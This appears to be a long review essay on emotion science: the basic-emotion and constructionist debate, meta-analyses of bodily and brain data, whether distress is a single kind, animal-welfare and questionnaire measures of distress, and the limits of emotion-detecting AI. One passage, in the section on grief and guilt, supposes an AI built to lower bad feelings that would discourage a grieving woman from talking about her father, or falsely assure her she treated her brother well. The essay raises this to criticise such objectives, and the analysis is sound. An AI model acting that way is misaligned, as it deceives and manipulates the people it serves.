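Barrett's group has tested the Himba, who live in southern Africa, with a different method. The researchers give people photographs of faces and ask them to group the ones that belong together, without supplying stories or emotion words. If people do not sort the faces into six piles, one for each basic emotion, then the everyday English categories are not the only obvious way to divide up faces.

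Byrnes points out that researchers on each side use the method that suits their argument. The stories may teach listeners an English category, so success does not show that they already thought in those terms. The sorting task can miss a real link between emotion and expression, because someone might sort photographs by another feature even if everyone in the village scowls when angry. Each side's fieldwork has supported its own view, and both sets of results can be correct.

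Ekman also photographed the Fore as they went about their day. He used what he knew about the situation in each picture to decide which emotion it showed, and concluded that the Fore made the predicted faces. In 2017 Crivelli and colleagues showed the same photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea. The islanders first described the faces in their own words and then chose from a list of nine options. Their answers matched Ekman's labels no more often than chance with either method. They also tended to interpret the gasping face that Ekman associates with fear as a threat to harm someone.

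This is a serious difficulty for the claim that everyone recognises the same expressions. It is weaker evidence about which expressions people make, because the islanders were judging still pictures of strangers from another society and did not know the situations. To find that out, researchers would have to film people during emotional events and code their facial movements. Barrett and colleagues searched for a study that had done this in a remote society and found none. The best-known evidence for universal expressions is therefore about how people interpret faces, although the theory also covers which expressions people make.

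### Heart rate, breathing and sweat

People cannot easily fake changes in the autonomic nervous system, such as a racing heart, so basic emotion theorists have long hoped to find a distinct pattern of these changes for each emotion. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies with more than 8,000 participants. Barrett, one of its senior authors, opposes the fingerprint theory and defends the population theory.

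The table gives some of their results. Each number is the average rise from a resting baseline, in standard deviations. The last column is for neutral material, which was not meant to cause emotion.

| Measure | Anger | Fear | Disgust | Happiness | Sadness | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Bursts of sweating | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
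| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.41 | −0.09 |

None of the bodily changes occurred in only one of the five emotions. Sweating increases by similar amounts in all five, so it shows that a person is probably reacting to something but not which emotion they have. Heart rate rises about as much in anger as in fear. Breathing may distinguish the emotions better, but the average for disgust comes from only two results, and the results for anger and fear differ widely between studies.

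The same emotion also produced different changes in different studies. Average heart rate during anger fell slightly in a 1953 study by Ax but rose considerably in a 2006 study by Anderson, Linden and Habra. Siegel and colleagues estimate that about 65 per cent of the variation in heart rate across anger studies, and 83 per cent across fear studies, came from something other than random sampling. Their corrections for unpublished studies suggested that most of the true average changes were even smaller.

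Even if no single measure identifies an emotion, a combination of measures might still provide a fingerprint. Siegel and colleagues therefore trained a computer program on most of the results and tested whether it could identify the emotion in the rest, repeating this until it had classified 241 cases. The program was right 76 times (31.5 per cent). That is better than guessing at random among five emotions and the neutral condition, which would score about 17 per cent, but barely better than answering "anger" every time, which would score 31.1 per cent because 75 of the cases were anger.

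The program did best on anger, identifying 46 of the 75 cases, a reliability of 61 per cent. However, it also answered "anger" for 43 of the 166 cases that were not anger, so its specificity was 74 per cent. It identified only 4 of the 37 cases of fear.

This result counts strongly against a simple bodily fingerprint, but it has limits. Few studies recorded every measurement the program needed, so the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values. The program also used group averages. If some participants in a study fumed and others seethed quietly, averaging them could hide each subgroup's pattern. Robert Levenson, who has long studied the physiology of emotion, suggests that laboratory methods may be too weak to bring out patterns that would appear in real life. Siegel and colleagues found that the method of inducing an emotion explained little of the variation, but they could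 not test inductions stronger than those in the existing studies.

They interpret the variation as part of what emotions are. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* uses fear as an example. The heart pumps more blood when a frightened person is about to run, but not when the person freezes and watches for danger. Bodily changes support actions, and people do different things when they are afraid. The explanation is plausible, but the studies rarely recorded what participants were preparing to do, and Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could not test it directly.

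Scarantino and Griffiths could accept the same explanation. They expect everyday fear to be a mixture, and they think even basic fear can lead to freezing or running. Siegel and colleagues list them among theorists who predict a characteristic pattern for each emotion, but Scarantino and Griffiths predict one only for the basic cases. The meta-analysis did not separate those cases from the others. The bodily evidence therefore refutes the view that all anger has one autonomic pattern, but leaves open whether sudden anger has one.

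### What emotion inductions prove

Lench, Flores and Bench (2011) combined 687 studies that induced emotions, and reached a much more favourable conclusion about basic emotions. They argued that happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety are evolved responses, each of which organises thinking, judgement, experience, behaviour and physiology. Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, including Barrett, replied in *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (2013) that the results do not show this.

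Their main objection is that Lench's team looked for differences of any sort. To show that anger is a distinct response, a researcher should predict a particular set of changes, such as a faster heartbeat, warmer skin and a lower estimate of risk, and then find that set consistently in studies of anger but not in studies of fear. Lench's team instead tested whether inducing an emotion changed the outcomes at all. Changes in opposite directions in two studies of anger could both have counted as evidence that anger has effects of its own.

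Lindquist and colleagues also point to the size of the differences, which were largest between emotions that differ in core affect, as a constructionist would expect. The average difference between inducing anger and inducing anxiety, which are both unpleasant and highly activated, was only .13. It was .27 between anger and sadness, which is also unpleasant but less activated. Happiness, which is pleasant, differed from anger by .70 and from anxiety by .96.

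The physiological results were weaker still. Anger and anxiety differed by .06 across 27 studies, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and no two unpleasant emotions differed reliably in physiology or behaviour. They differed consistently only in people's own reports, by between .24 and 1.61. Reports are also the easiest measure to influence, because participants who have just watched a sad film can usually guess what the researcher hopes they will feel.

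The objection about direction is correct, so the 687 studies do not establish what Lench's team claimed. But Lindquist and colleagues are less convincing when they use the same combined figures as evidence for their own view. If Lench's team combined heart rate, breathing and sweating into a single physiological total, two emotions with very different patterns could have similar totals. The comparisons of behaviour also involved only four to six studies each, too few to rule out a difference. The 2018 meta-analysis kept the bodily measures separate and is better evidence for the constructionist view.

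A successful induction shows that a film or insult changed something, and usually that participants described the change with the expected word. It doesn't show whether the same mechanism produced the change each time, and researchers have increasingly turned to the brain to answer that question.

### Brain regions and brain patterns

Researchers first used brain imaging to look for regions active in one emotion but not in others. A 2010 meta-analysis by Vytal and Hamann supported basic emotion theory. It found that fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness each had consistent areas of activation that distinguished it from the rest. Lindquist, Barrett and others disputed this in a 2012 meta-analysis, which found little evidence that any region belongs to a single emotion. The amygdala, which many people think of as the brain's fear centre, was active in other emotions too. In their view,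 the regions involved in emotion carry out general operations that the brain also uses for other purposes.

An emotion might instead have a pattern of activity spread over many brain regions, which can also be active in other emotions. Researchers look for such patterns by training a computer program on many brain scans labelled with the person's emotion, then testing whether it can label new scans. They call this *decoding*.

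Decoding emotions from brain activity often works well. In *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, researchers trained a program on some of a participant's scans, then had it rank nine emotions from most to least likely for each of the others. It ranked the correct emotion roughly second on average, compared with fifth for random guessing, and did much better than chance for every emotion. *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* reports that researchers could identify dozens of emotions from the brain activity of people watching videos. Each emotion had its own configuration of regions, which was consistent across participants. In most regions, a model that used emotion categories predicted activity better than one that used dimensions such as pleasantness.

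These results rule out the idea that emotions differ only in how pleasant and activated they are, but Barrett does not hold that idea. Her theory also predicts that the brain differs between anger and fear, because a person's concepts, memories and plans help to make an episode one or the other. The disagreement is about whether anger has the same brain pattern each time, and the evidence for that is weaker. Barrett and colleagues note that research groups have each found patterns for anger, sadness and fear, but that these patterns do not match across studies.

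### Why decoding does not reveal a shared mechanism

A program trained to distinguish photographs of jade from photographs of green glass could become very accurate even though "jade" covers two minerals, because it needs only some combination of features that separates both minerals from glass. Its success would not show that jade is one kind of stone. In the same way, a program could separate anger from sadness even if "anger" covered several brain states.

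This is partly because a researcher labels which scans show anger, and the program searches for whatever best separates them from the others. The resulting pattern is a statistical summary, which may not match any single episode of anger. Two people's anger might involve different parts of the pattern, with none in common.

Programs can also use differences that have nothing to do with emotion. If the fear videos mostly show snakes and the sadness videos mostly show funerals, a program may distinguish fear from sadness using activity in visual areas. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* classifies five emotions from pooled studies and analyzes this problem. Ideally, studies of each emotion would use the same mixture of pictures, films and other methods, but researchers who pool existing studies cannot choose the methods.

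A stricter test is *unsupervised* classification, in which the program groups the data by similarity without seeing the emotion labels, and the researchers then check whether the groups correspond to emotions. When Siegel and colleagues tried this with their bodily measurements, the match was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 (the groups are unrelated to the labels) to 1 (they match perfectly).

Doyle, Lane and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised classification reveals consistency and degeneracy in neural network patterns of emotion*, used a similar approach to look for different kinds of anger in the brain. They scanned 24 people who listened to unpleasant music and made themselves feel angry or anxious. They measured how activity in 11 large brain networks rose and fell together, and their program sorted the participants into groups with similar connections.

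Some connections were consistent for anger and others for anxiety. But the participants also fell into groups that had different patterns for the same emotion, and differences in what they felt did not explain the groups. Biologists use the term *degeneracy* for cases like this, in which different pathways produce the same outcome. Similarly, a pendulum clock and a quartz clock can keep the same time using different mechanisms.

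Doyle and colleagues interpret their findings as support for constructionism. The subgroups fit Barrett's prediction of variety, but a basic emotion theorist could also draw on the consistent patterns. Scarantino and Griffiths would want to know whether some groups resemble basic anger more than others. The study had only 24 participants, so the same groups might not appear in another sample. Participants also generated anger on purpose while lying in a scanner, which is very different from getting angry because someone pokes you in the back outside a nightclub.

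Another brain study, *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory*, measured how many participants showed activity in the same place during the same emotion. Even with a lenient threshold, the largest overlap was 7 participants (19 per cent) for anger, 16 per cent for sadness and 19 per cent for happiness. Such small overlaps are evidence against a fixed centre for anger. They are weaker evidence against the theory that each emotion has a pattern spread widely across the brain. Some of the mismatch could also be noise, because a single person's scans are often unstable. Comparing each participant's brain activity during anger on different days would help show how much.

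Panksepp's version of basic emotion theory is hard to test with brain scans because they measure blood flow across thousands of neurons at once, while his proposed circuits depend partly on small groups of cells deep in the brain. Animal experiments can be more direct, because researchers can activate particular cells and see what the animal does. Physiologists have known for decades that stimulating one area of a cat's hypothalamus makes it hiss, arch its back and strike, while stimulating a neighbouring area makes it stalk and bite quietly, as if hunting.

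This is much better evidence of an inherited mechanism than a correlation in human scans, because the stimulation causes the behaviour. It also shows that the mechanisms need not match our words, since an observer might call both kinds of attack aggressive. But it does not show that most human anger uses the circuit that produces hissing. Someone who writes a cold letter of complaint may be angry without activating it. Barrett would add that calling the cat's state "rage" assumes what the experiment is meant to prove. Panksepp can reply that the name does not matter as long as the same circuit produces similar effects in cats, rats and people.

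### Do the two camps disagree?

Byrnes thinks Barrett and Ekman disagree less than they suppose, because each has mainly argued against an extreme view. Ekman argues against the idea that facial expressions are pure convention, with nothing in common across cultures, and Barrett against the idea that everyday concepts such as anger match inborn programs of behaviour one to one. Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of .30 between emotions and faces, which refutes both ideas because it is above zero but short of perfect. Byrnes thinks Ekman probably rejects one-to-one matching for the most part, but he is unsure whether Barrett rejects the idea that expressions are pure convention.

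Byrnes proposes that cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem control a set of innate human behaviours, such as vomiting, laughing and the Duchenne smile. He thinks people also learn emotion concepts, as they learn any others, and store them in the cortex. In his view, Ekman is describing the behaviours and Barrett the concepts. He compares this to anatomy, where human hands have the same structure everywhere but languages divide the body up differently. One Amazonian language has an ordinary word for the bump at the base of the thumb, for which English has only the obscure "thenar eminence". A textbook on the bones of the hand shouldn't keep digressing into words for hands.

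Ekman and Barrett have each said things that give this reading some support. Ekman does not think all anger is alike, and he has studied how people control their faces to suit their culture. Barrett accepted in an interview that vomiting, freezing, running and fainting are innate in all humans. Byrnes asks why laughing and smiling should not count as innate too, especially since blind babies smile without being taught. Barrett might answer that some expressions recur because they are useful. For example, widening the eyes improves peripheral vision, so people everywhere might do it when danger could come from any side.

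Byrnes himself points out a weakness in the comparison with anatomy. Learning a concept of grief may change how a person grieves, whereas learning a word for part of the thumb does not change the thumb. A bereaved person might become sleepy, for example, because their culture expects it. Byrnes allows for this by supposing that learned predictions in the cortex can trigger innate behaviours, so a person may cry partly because their brain has learned that this is a situation for crying. Barrett goes further and holds that concepts are part of every emotion. She also told Byrnes that he had exaggerated the view she opposes, and that she rejects weaker versions of it too.

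His account is most persuasive about faces. People can inherit a smile and still learn when to smile and what to call the feeling that goes with it. But a smile is a single behaviour, whereas an affect program is supposed to coordinate the face, the body and attention. People could inherit these parts without inheriting a program that coordinates them. The evidence from bodies suggests that the parts often occur without each other, at least across the varied episodes that people call anger or fear.

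Ekman and Barrett therefore still disagree about what people inherit. Ekman thinks evolution supplied whole emotions, while Barrett thinks it supplied simpler actions and bodily systems that the brain can combine in many ways. They also disagree about what causes an emotion. Ekman thinks a sudden threat can set off fear before any learned concept plays a part, while Barrett thinks the brain is already using past experience when the heart speeds up. Both theories allow for a frightened face, so a photograph of one cannot settle what produced it.

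Scarantino and Griffiths raise a third question, whether the quick, automatic episodes form a natural kind within the larger mixture. Almost none of the studies so far have tested this, because they sort episodes by the word that participants or researchers use for them. A better experiment would compare people who suddenly lose their footing with people worrying about a medical result, recording their faces, bodies and brains and what each person was about to do. If responses in the first group were much more alike than those in the second, and stayed alike in other settings and countries, there would be a good case that basic fear, the quick and automatic sort, is a natural kind, even though fear as a whole has no distinctive pattern.

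## Whether distress is a single kind

Designers might avoid the dispute over anger, fear and guilt by giving an AI the objective of stopping people from feeling bad, whichever emotion they have. This would be simpler only if bad feelings share something that designers can measure and influence. Philosophers and psychologists have looked for this shared feature in unpleasantness, in pain, and in the fact that people do not want these states.

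### Unpleasantness

Barrett argued in 2006 that core affect was a better category for science than anger or fear. Psychologists often draw core affect as a circle. The horizontal axis, *valence*, runs from agony to ecstasy, and the vertical axis runs from sleep to frantic excitement. Core affect need not be about anything, but anger usually is. Fear and guilt are both on the unpleasant side, so an objective based only on valence need not distinguish them.

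*Core Affect and Natural Affective Kinds* (Scarantino, 2009) reviews Barrett's evidence that core affect is a natural kind. People's ratings of their own sadness, fear and other negative emotions rise and fall together so closely that measuring each one separately often adds no information. A 2000 review by John Cacioppo and colleagues also found that bodily changes distinguish positive from negative emotions more clearly than they distinguish particular emotions. The experiments that Lindquist and colleagues re-examined fit this pattern. Barrett called the case "suggestive" and said it needed more evidence.

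Scarantino replies that core affect meets Barrett's own standard less well than anger does. People are in some state of core affect from birth to death, so the category contains every episode of anger, fear and joy, as well as sleep, fatigue, serenity and concentration. If anger is too varied to support general findings, a category that includes all anger and much else must be even more varied. Every state of core affect has some degree of pleasantness and activation, but psychologists can infer nothing of interest from that. For example, findings about core affect in sudden fear will not help them explain fatigue.

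This is a good argument that states of core affect do not form a kind. But a designer could answer that valence is a quantity, like temperature. Soup and stars both have a temperature without belonging to a single kind, yet physicists can predict a great deal from a thing's temperature without knowing what it is. Valence would be like temperature if a given degree of unpleasantness had similar effects whatever caused it. It might instead be like a price index, which can rise by the same amount one year because of food and the next because of rent. A government that knew only the index would not know how to respond to a rise. Barrett's recent work fits the price index better, because she now describes pleasantness as a feature that summarises many detailed signals in the brain.

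The close correlation between people's ratings of sadness and fear does not establish whether distress is a single kind. Illness or bereavement can make someone both sad and afraid, so the ratings could rise together even if sadness and fear had separate mechanisms.

Scarantino leaves open whether "negative emotion" is a natural kind. He recommends dividing both core affect and anger, and looking for kinds among the parts. Martinez Bedard (2008), in *Is Core Affect a Natural Kind?*, a thesis he supervised, concludes that core affect is not a kind but that four subsets of it may be. She follows a rule that the philosopher Carl Craver calls *kind splitting*. When scientists find that separate mechanisms produce what they took to be one kind, they should divide it into one kind for each mechanism. By this rule, unpleasantness is a single kind only if the same mechanism makes grief, nausea and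 boredom unpleasant.

### Pain

Griffiths used pain, which looks like a simpler target than emotion, as a model of how particular emotions might split into different kinds. As Murphy and Stich explain, he took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in 1978 that the everyday concept of pain is incoherent. People think that nothing can be in pain unless it feels a certain way, but they also attribute pain to a creature because it avoids harmful things and has the right sort of processing behind the avoidance. The feeling and the function occur together in humans, and perhaps in other animals with similar brains, but they need not elsewhere. This is why people are unsure whether a squid or a computer could be in pain. Learning more about squid may not help them, because the concept does not settle whether the feeling or the function matters.

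Griffiths expects affect programs and moods to divide in the same way. Two species might inherit the same steps for processing danger but carry them out with different brain chemistry. If the feeling of fear depends on the chemistry, only one of them might have it. Murphy and Stich apply this idea to a theory that depression is a useful response to losing status, because it makes an individual rethink a failed social strategy. They imagine a robot that behaves and thinks as depressed people do but does not feel sad, and the everyday concept of depression does not determine whether the robot is depressed.

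Feeling and function don't seem to always go together in people, so the distinction matters to a company that wants to avoid hurting its human users, even if it ignores squid and robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *pain asymbolia*, a syndrome in which people say they are in pain but show none of the usual signs of finding it unpleasant. Dennett discussed patients who received morphine after their pain had started and reported that the pain was still intense but they no longer minded it.

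The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn't Painful* points out that people born insensitive to pain, and soldiers who do not notice terrible wounds, appear to have no pain at all, so they do not show that pain can be neutral. Asymbolia is better evidence, but it depends on patients' own use of the word "pain", and they could be describing a sensation that only resembles it. If we take the patients at their word, a person can be in pain without suffering from it, and an objective that counted pains would include some that nobody minds.

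Corns (2023) argues in *Promiscuous Kinds and Individual Minds* that even ordinary pain is not a natural kind. Genetic, chemical, biological, psychological and social mechanisms combine differently each time someone is in pain, and none of them is specific to pain. Corns accepts that scientists can make useful generalisations about pain, but thinks they could always predict and explain more by referring to something else. She thinks the same of headaches and labour pain.

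Corns still thinks pain is real. Saying that a man is in pain may be the best everyday explanation of why he is limping and short-tempered, and she considers that enough reason to believe in it. She uses the term *promiscuous kinds* for categories that are best for some everyday purpose but for no scientific one. In *Pain eliminativism* she had already argued that Dennett's case is at best a reason for scientists, and not for anyone else, to stop using the word "pain".

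Matthew Fulkerson objects that differences between individual pains do not matter as long as the pains share enough properties to generalise about, and that specific types of pain do share many. Corns replies that a shared feeling, at least, would not be enough. Eating an orange may feel a particular way, but scientists may never have any use for generalisations about that feeling. This reply also applies to distress, because even if all bad feelings were bad in exactly the same way, researchers might learn little by studying them as a group.

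Her standard is demanding, however, because it excludes any category that scientists could improve on. Scientists who can observe nerves and genes may find better categories than "pain", but a company that knows its users only through what they type may not. "Pain" or "distress" could therefore be the best category the company has without being a natural kind.

### States that people do not want

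The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that the unpleasantness of pain consists in an immediate desire for the sensation to stop. In *Suffering and Virtue* (2018), Michael Brady defended the related view that people suffer when they have an unpleasant experience and want it to end. On views like these, people's desire for bad states to end may be what unites those states.

A *normative kind* is a category whose members share an evaluation rather than a mechanism. Weeds, for example, are plants that gardeners do not want, and botanists would learn little by studying them as a group. Murphy and Stich suggested that mental disorders may be unified only in this way, as "ways of going wrong". Doris, in his review of Griffiths's book, extended their suggestion to emotion. He proposed that all episodes of anger belong together when we ask whether anger is warranted, and that negative emotions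 belong together because we wish not to have them. The concept of emotion would then get its unity from practices such as self-criticism.

Griffiths accepts that emotion categories work in this way, and sees this as an addition to his own view. But he denies that people could keep judging all anger by the same standards after learning that different mechanisms produce it. If people came to believe that anger like that of the man in the nightclub queue was an automatic response, with the square-mouthed threat face of a subordinate chimpanzee, they would think it less voluntary than most anger and judge it differently. Someone could insist that the man was not truly angry, but Griffiths answers that chimpanzees would then never be truly angry either, which amounts to admitting that there is more than one kind of anger.

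He also argues that people use the same categories to judge behaviour and to predict it. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder became a diagnosis because adults found certain behaviour in children unacceptable. Supporters and critics of the diagnosis can agree on that, but they disagree about how much else these children have in common. Changing values can alter a category too. Ian Hacking traced how the definition of child abuse has changed since the 1960s, and Griffiths notes that such changes can reflect new ideas about how parents should treat children as well as new discoveries.

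The nightclub example is convincing about blame, because blame depends on how much control a person had. It is less convincing about Doris's other proposal. A man with toothache wants it to stop whether the cause is an abscess or a cracked filling. But explanations sometimes change what people mind. Kurth's coffee drinker, for example, might stop worrying about his jitters once the barista admits to serving him caffeine.

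Even if Doris is right, his proposal only identifies which states to count. A designer could know that a state is unwanted without knowing what causes it or what would relieve it.

### Grief, guilt and a ghost story

A phobia of spiders counts as distress whether we define distress as unpleasant feeling or as unwanted feeling. The fear feels bad, the person wants it to stop, and on reflection they would rather not have it. It is also unwarranted, since the spider is harmless. The woman from the introduction is a harder case. Suppose she grieves for her father, feels guilty because she really was unfair to her brother, and enjoys being frightened by a ghost story.

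| State | Feels bad? | Wants it to stop at the time? | Would rather not have it, on reflection? | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phobia of spiders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grief for her father | Yes | Often | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Guilt about her brother | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Fear during a ghost story | Partly | No | No | No |

Grief shows that "we wish not to have it" has two meanings. A woman whose father has died may want her grief to stop on a bad night. But she might refuse a pill that would remove it for good, because she would think it wrong to feel nothing about his death. A system that aimed only to improve valence would have a reason to keep her from talking about him.

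Her guilt is unwanted but warranted, so Doris's two evaluations of it conflict. A system could relieve it by telling her she had treated her brother well. She would feel better, but she would believe something false and have less reason to apologise. If she had done nothing wrong, the same reassurance would be true, and few people would object to it. The guilt might feel identical in both cases, so no measure of how bad it feels could distinguish them.

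The ghost story is the reverse, because she wants a fear that nothing in the room warrants. Its valence is hard to state because she may feel pleasure and dread together, and a single scale from agony to ecstasy has only one point for both. It is clearer that she wants the fear, but she could change her mind halfway through the story, and a request she made at the start would then no longer show what she wants.

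These cases are a reason to ask people what they want rather than measure how bad they feel. The cases also show that people's answers depend on whether they are asked about the moment or about their lives as a whole. Infants and animals cannot answer either question in words.

### Distress in laboratory animals

American regulations require laboratories to minimise pain and distress in animals, but the Animal Welfare Act uses the word "distress" without defining it, and people who work with animals have had to apply it without an agreed definition. The introduction to the National Research Council's *Recognition and Alleviation of Pain and Distress in Laboratory Animals* (1992) opens with a quotation saying that another being's suffering is strictly unknowable, but that there is practical evidence of it. In June 2000 the council held a workshop on how to define pain and distress, where the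 pharmacologist G. F. Gebhart's *Scientific Issues of Pain and Distress* discussed the 1992 definitions. The following month the US Department of Agriculture proposed a definition of distress, which proved controversial. The department had no separate category for distressing procedures at the time, so laboratories had to report them under pain.

In 2008, a new committee distinguished distress from both pain and stress in the National Research Council's *Recognition and Alleviation of Distress in Laboratory Animals*. Stress is a real or perceived disturbance of an animal's bodily balance or psychological well-being. The animal responds with changes in behaviour, hormones and the immune system, which usually help it adapt. According to most definitions, distress is an unpleasant state in which the animal's attempts to cope fail to restore its balance, but the committee wrote that it had not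 produced a distinct definition of its own.

Whether an animal copes with a bad experience can depend on how much control it has and how long the experience lasts, as well as on how intense it is. In one set of experiments, rats received electric shocks of the same intensity and duration, but only the rats that could not end the shocks developed clear signs of distress. A short period of restraint causes few problems, while a long one can cause stomach ulcers. The physiologist Gary Moberg explained such effects by supposing that an animal has limited biological reserves. Once severe or prolonged stress has used them up, the animal has to draw on resources it needs for other things, so a distressed young animal may stop growing normally.

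On this account, briefly restraining a rodent may make it feel bad without causing distress, because it can still adapt. A distressed animal may behave normally while its blood pressure rises or its immune system weakens. Scientists disagree about whether a definition of distress should mention feelings. The committee thought that no physiological measure could directly assess an animal's mental well-being. It added that even an agreed definition would not work for every species and condition, because an animal's strain, age, sex and surroundings all affect how it responds.

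The bodily signs of stress also do not show whether an experience is unpleasant. Voluntary exercise raises stress hormones in much the same pattern as unpleasant events do. The committee therefore looked at what animals choose. It counts a stressor as unpleasant if the animal will act to end it, and pleasurable if the animal will act to obtain it. This test is close to Doris's criterion, but it applies to creatures that cannot say what they wish. It is limited because animals may seek things that harm them, such as cocaine, which is one of the committee's own examples.

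Instead of defining distress, the National Research Council recommended combining several behavioural and physiological measures with the judgement of researchers, vets and caretakers who know how the animals normally behave. It also recommended that researchers set limits in advance, such as a maximum loss of body weight, and relieve an animal's distress when the animal reaches one. Under US government principles, researchers should assume that whatever causes pain or distress in people may also cause it in other animals, unless there is evidence against this.

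These rules can protect animals without settling what distress is. A limit on weight loss is useful whether an animal has stopped eating because of fear, infection or loneliness. But staff still have to find the cause before they can help, and an animal whose weight stays steady may be distressed in some other way.

### Distress as a score

People can describe their feelings, so psychologists who study distress in human populations mostly use questionnaires. In 2002 Ronald Kessler and colleagues published two widely used ones, the K10 and a shorter version called the K6. They were meant to measure "non-specific psychological distress", which many mental disorders have in common. The K6 asks how often in the past 30 days a person felt:

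- nervous
- hopeless
- restless or fidgety
- so depressed that nothing could cheer them up
- that everything was an effort
- worthless

The K6 distress scale has six questions. Each answer scores from 0 for "none of the time" to 4 for "all of the time", so totals range from 0 to 24. The K10 has ten questions, including one about feeling tired for no good reason. Researchers often score its answers from 1 to 5, so totals range from 10 to 50. On that range, Australia's statistics bureau classes totals of 22 to 29 as high distress and totals of 30 or more as very high.

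Users of the K6 commonly treat a score of 13 or more as a sign of probable serious mental illness, meaning a disorder that substantially impairs a person's life. In a 2003 study by Kessler and colleagues, this cut-off identified 36 per cent of the people who had such an illness and ruled out 96 per cent of those who did not. If 60 people in a group of 1,000 had a serious mental illness, the test would identify about 22 of them and wrongly flag about 38 others. The cut-off is therefore more useful for estimating how common serious mental illness is, or for deciding whom to interview, than for diagnosing individuals.

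Very different people can have the same total. Someone who is nervous, restless and exhausted all of the time, and hopeless a little of the time, scores 13. So does someone who is hopeless, depressed and worthless all of the time, and nervous a little of the time. In a 2006 analysis of the K10, Brooks, Beard and Steel found that its questions formed four groups: nervousness, agitation, fatigue and low mood. The total can still predict illness, because each of these problems may be a sign that something is wrong, but that doesn't show that they share a mechanism or respond to the same treatment.

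These questionnaires also leave out most of what distinguishes grief, warranted guilt and chosen fear. A newly bereaved woman could score well above 13 because the K6 does not record why she feels hopeless. Her guilt about her brother would raise her score only if it made her feel worthless or caused another feeling on the list. An evening with a ghost story would hardly change her score.

The K6 and the animal committee's standard could give different results for the same person. A widower who often feels hopeless but eats, sleeps and works as usual could score high on the K6 although, by the committee's standard, he is coping. A carer who says she is fine while months of strain raise her blood pressure and weaken her immune system could score low and still meet most of the committee's description of distress.

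## What emotion-detecting AI measures

Emotion-detecting AI estimates how people feel from their faces, voices or writing, whereas questionnaires such as the K6 rely on people's own reports. Researchers in *affective computing* have built such detectors for more than three decades, and organisations use them in hiring, mental health services, call centres and cars. Most detectors learn from examples that onlookers have labelled, so they predict which word an onlooker would use for an expression, and that word may not describe what the person feels.

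### From a list of labels to an answer

Developers of software that detects emotions, such as anger in customers' phone calls, first choose a set of labels. Many use Ekman's six basic emotions, or Plutchik's eight, which add trust and anticipation. For text, a popular choice is GoEmotions, a set of 27 that includes gratitude, remorse and annoyance. Others use numerical scales for valence, arousal and often *dominance*, meaning how much in control a person is.

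A detector cannot report an emotion that is missing from its labels. Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, note that developers often leave out guilt, nostalgia and ambivalence because annotators find them hard to label and examples are scarce. A detector with Ekman's six labels would have to label the guilt of the woman in the introduction as sadness or fear, or miss it. Label sets are also hard to combine. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, sorted more than forty emotions from four label sets into seven groups. They put remorse, sympathy and disapproval under sadness, and gave disgust its own group, although in one of the four sets it is a form of anger.

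Next, the company pays annotators to listen to recorded calls and choose a label for each. The most common label for a call becomes its "correct" answer. The annotators are usually strangers to the caller and know only what is in the recording. The developers then train a program by adjusting it until its answers match the annotators' labels as closely as possible.

The finished program gives each label a score, and many products show only the highest-scoring label. A score of 0.7 for anger means, at best, that annotators would label about 70 per cent of similar calls as angry, not that the caller is 70 per cent angry.

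No one needs to know what the caller felt at any point in this process. If annotators mistake loud, cheerful callers for angry ones, a program that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking speakers to label their own recordings, but most developers rely on other people's labels. The difference matters because research on faces and bodies shows that expressions are often unreliable signs of feelings.

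### What annotators disagree about

Researchers often train and test detectors on IEMOCAP, a 2008 collection of acted conversations. Three annotators chose an emotion for each utterance, and annotators separately rated its valence, arousal and dominance. Larsen and colleagues found that all the annotators agreed on the emotion in only about 20 per cent of utterances, and that nearly 25 per cent had no clear majority. The rest, more than half of the total, have a "correct" label that at least one annotator did not choose.

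The labels also fit the ratings poorly. Utterances labeled "happy" vary widely in arousal and dominance instead of clustering in one region of the scales. Annotators also rated different emotions as more alike than Russell's model of the three scales predicts. We would expect this if each label covers a varied group of expressions, but it is weak evidence about emotions themselves because the speakers were acting and onlookers gave the ratings.

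Larsen and colleagues then tested a program that identifies emotions from sound. They scored it by F1, which has a maximum of 1. For anger, for example, F1 combines the share of the program's "anger" answers that are correct with the share of angry utterances it finds. The program scored 0.332 on the whole collection and 0.496 on the utterances where annotators agreed most closely on the label. Published scores for emotion detectors can therefore look better if researchers first remove the ambiguous cases, but a call centre cannot remove them.

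The researchers recommend replacing emotion categories with continuous scales. Their results give this limited support, since keeping only the utterances with the most consistent ratings slightly lowered the program's score. However, that score was still based on categories, so the test does not show how well the program would have predicted the ratings.

The researchers also gave the same utterances to three programs, one that used the words, one that used the sound and one that used the speaker's face. All three agreed on 4.18 per cent of utterances and gave three different answers for 54 per cent. Three programs picking at random from six equally likely labels would all agree about 2.8 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement has technical causes, since other developers had trained the programs on different data and the sound program had no label for disgust. Even so, two companies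 that bought different programs from among these three would get very different results.

Agreement among programs doesn't guarantee that they are correct either. In one scene, a speaker with an exaggerated smile says that it is a nice day and asks why they are arguing. All three programs classified the speaker as "happy", while the annotators heard anger or frustration. The annotators were probably right, because people use sarcasm and forced smiles in arguments, but the annotators were also interpreting what they saw and heard.

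### Anger and dialect

Annotators may misjudge people who speak differently from them. Dorn and colleagues tested emotion detectors on African American Vernacular English, a dialect in which "they be late" can mean that they are habitually late. The researchers collected 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014 and measured how many features of the dialect each one had. Twelve people labelled a sample of 875. For tweets with many of these features, the researchers counted only the labels of three African American annotators who speak the dialect.

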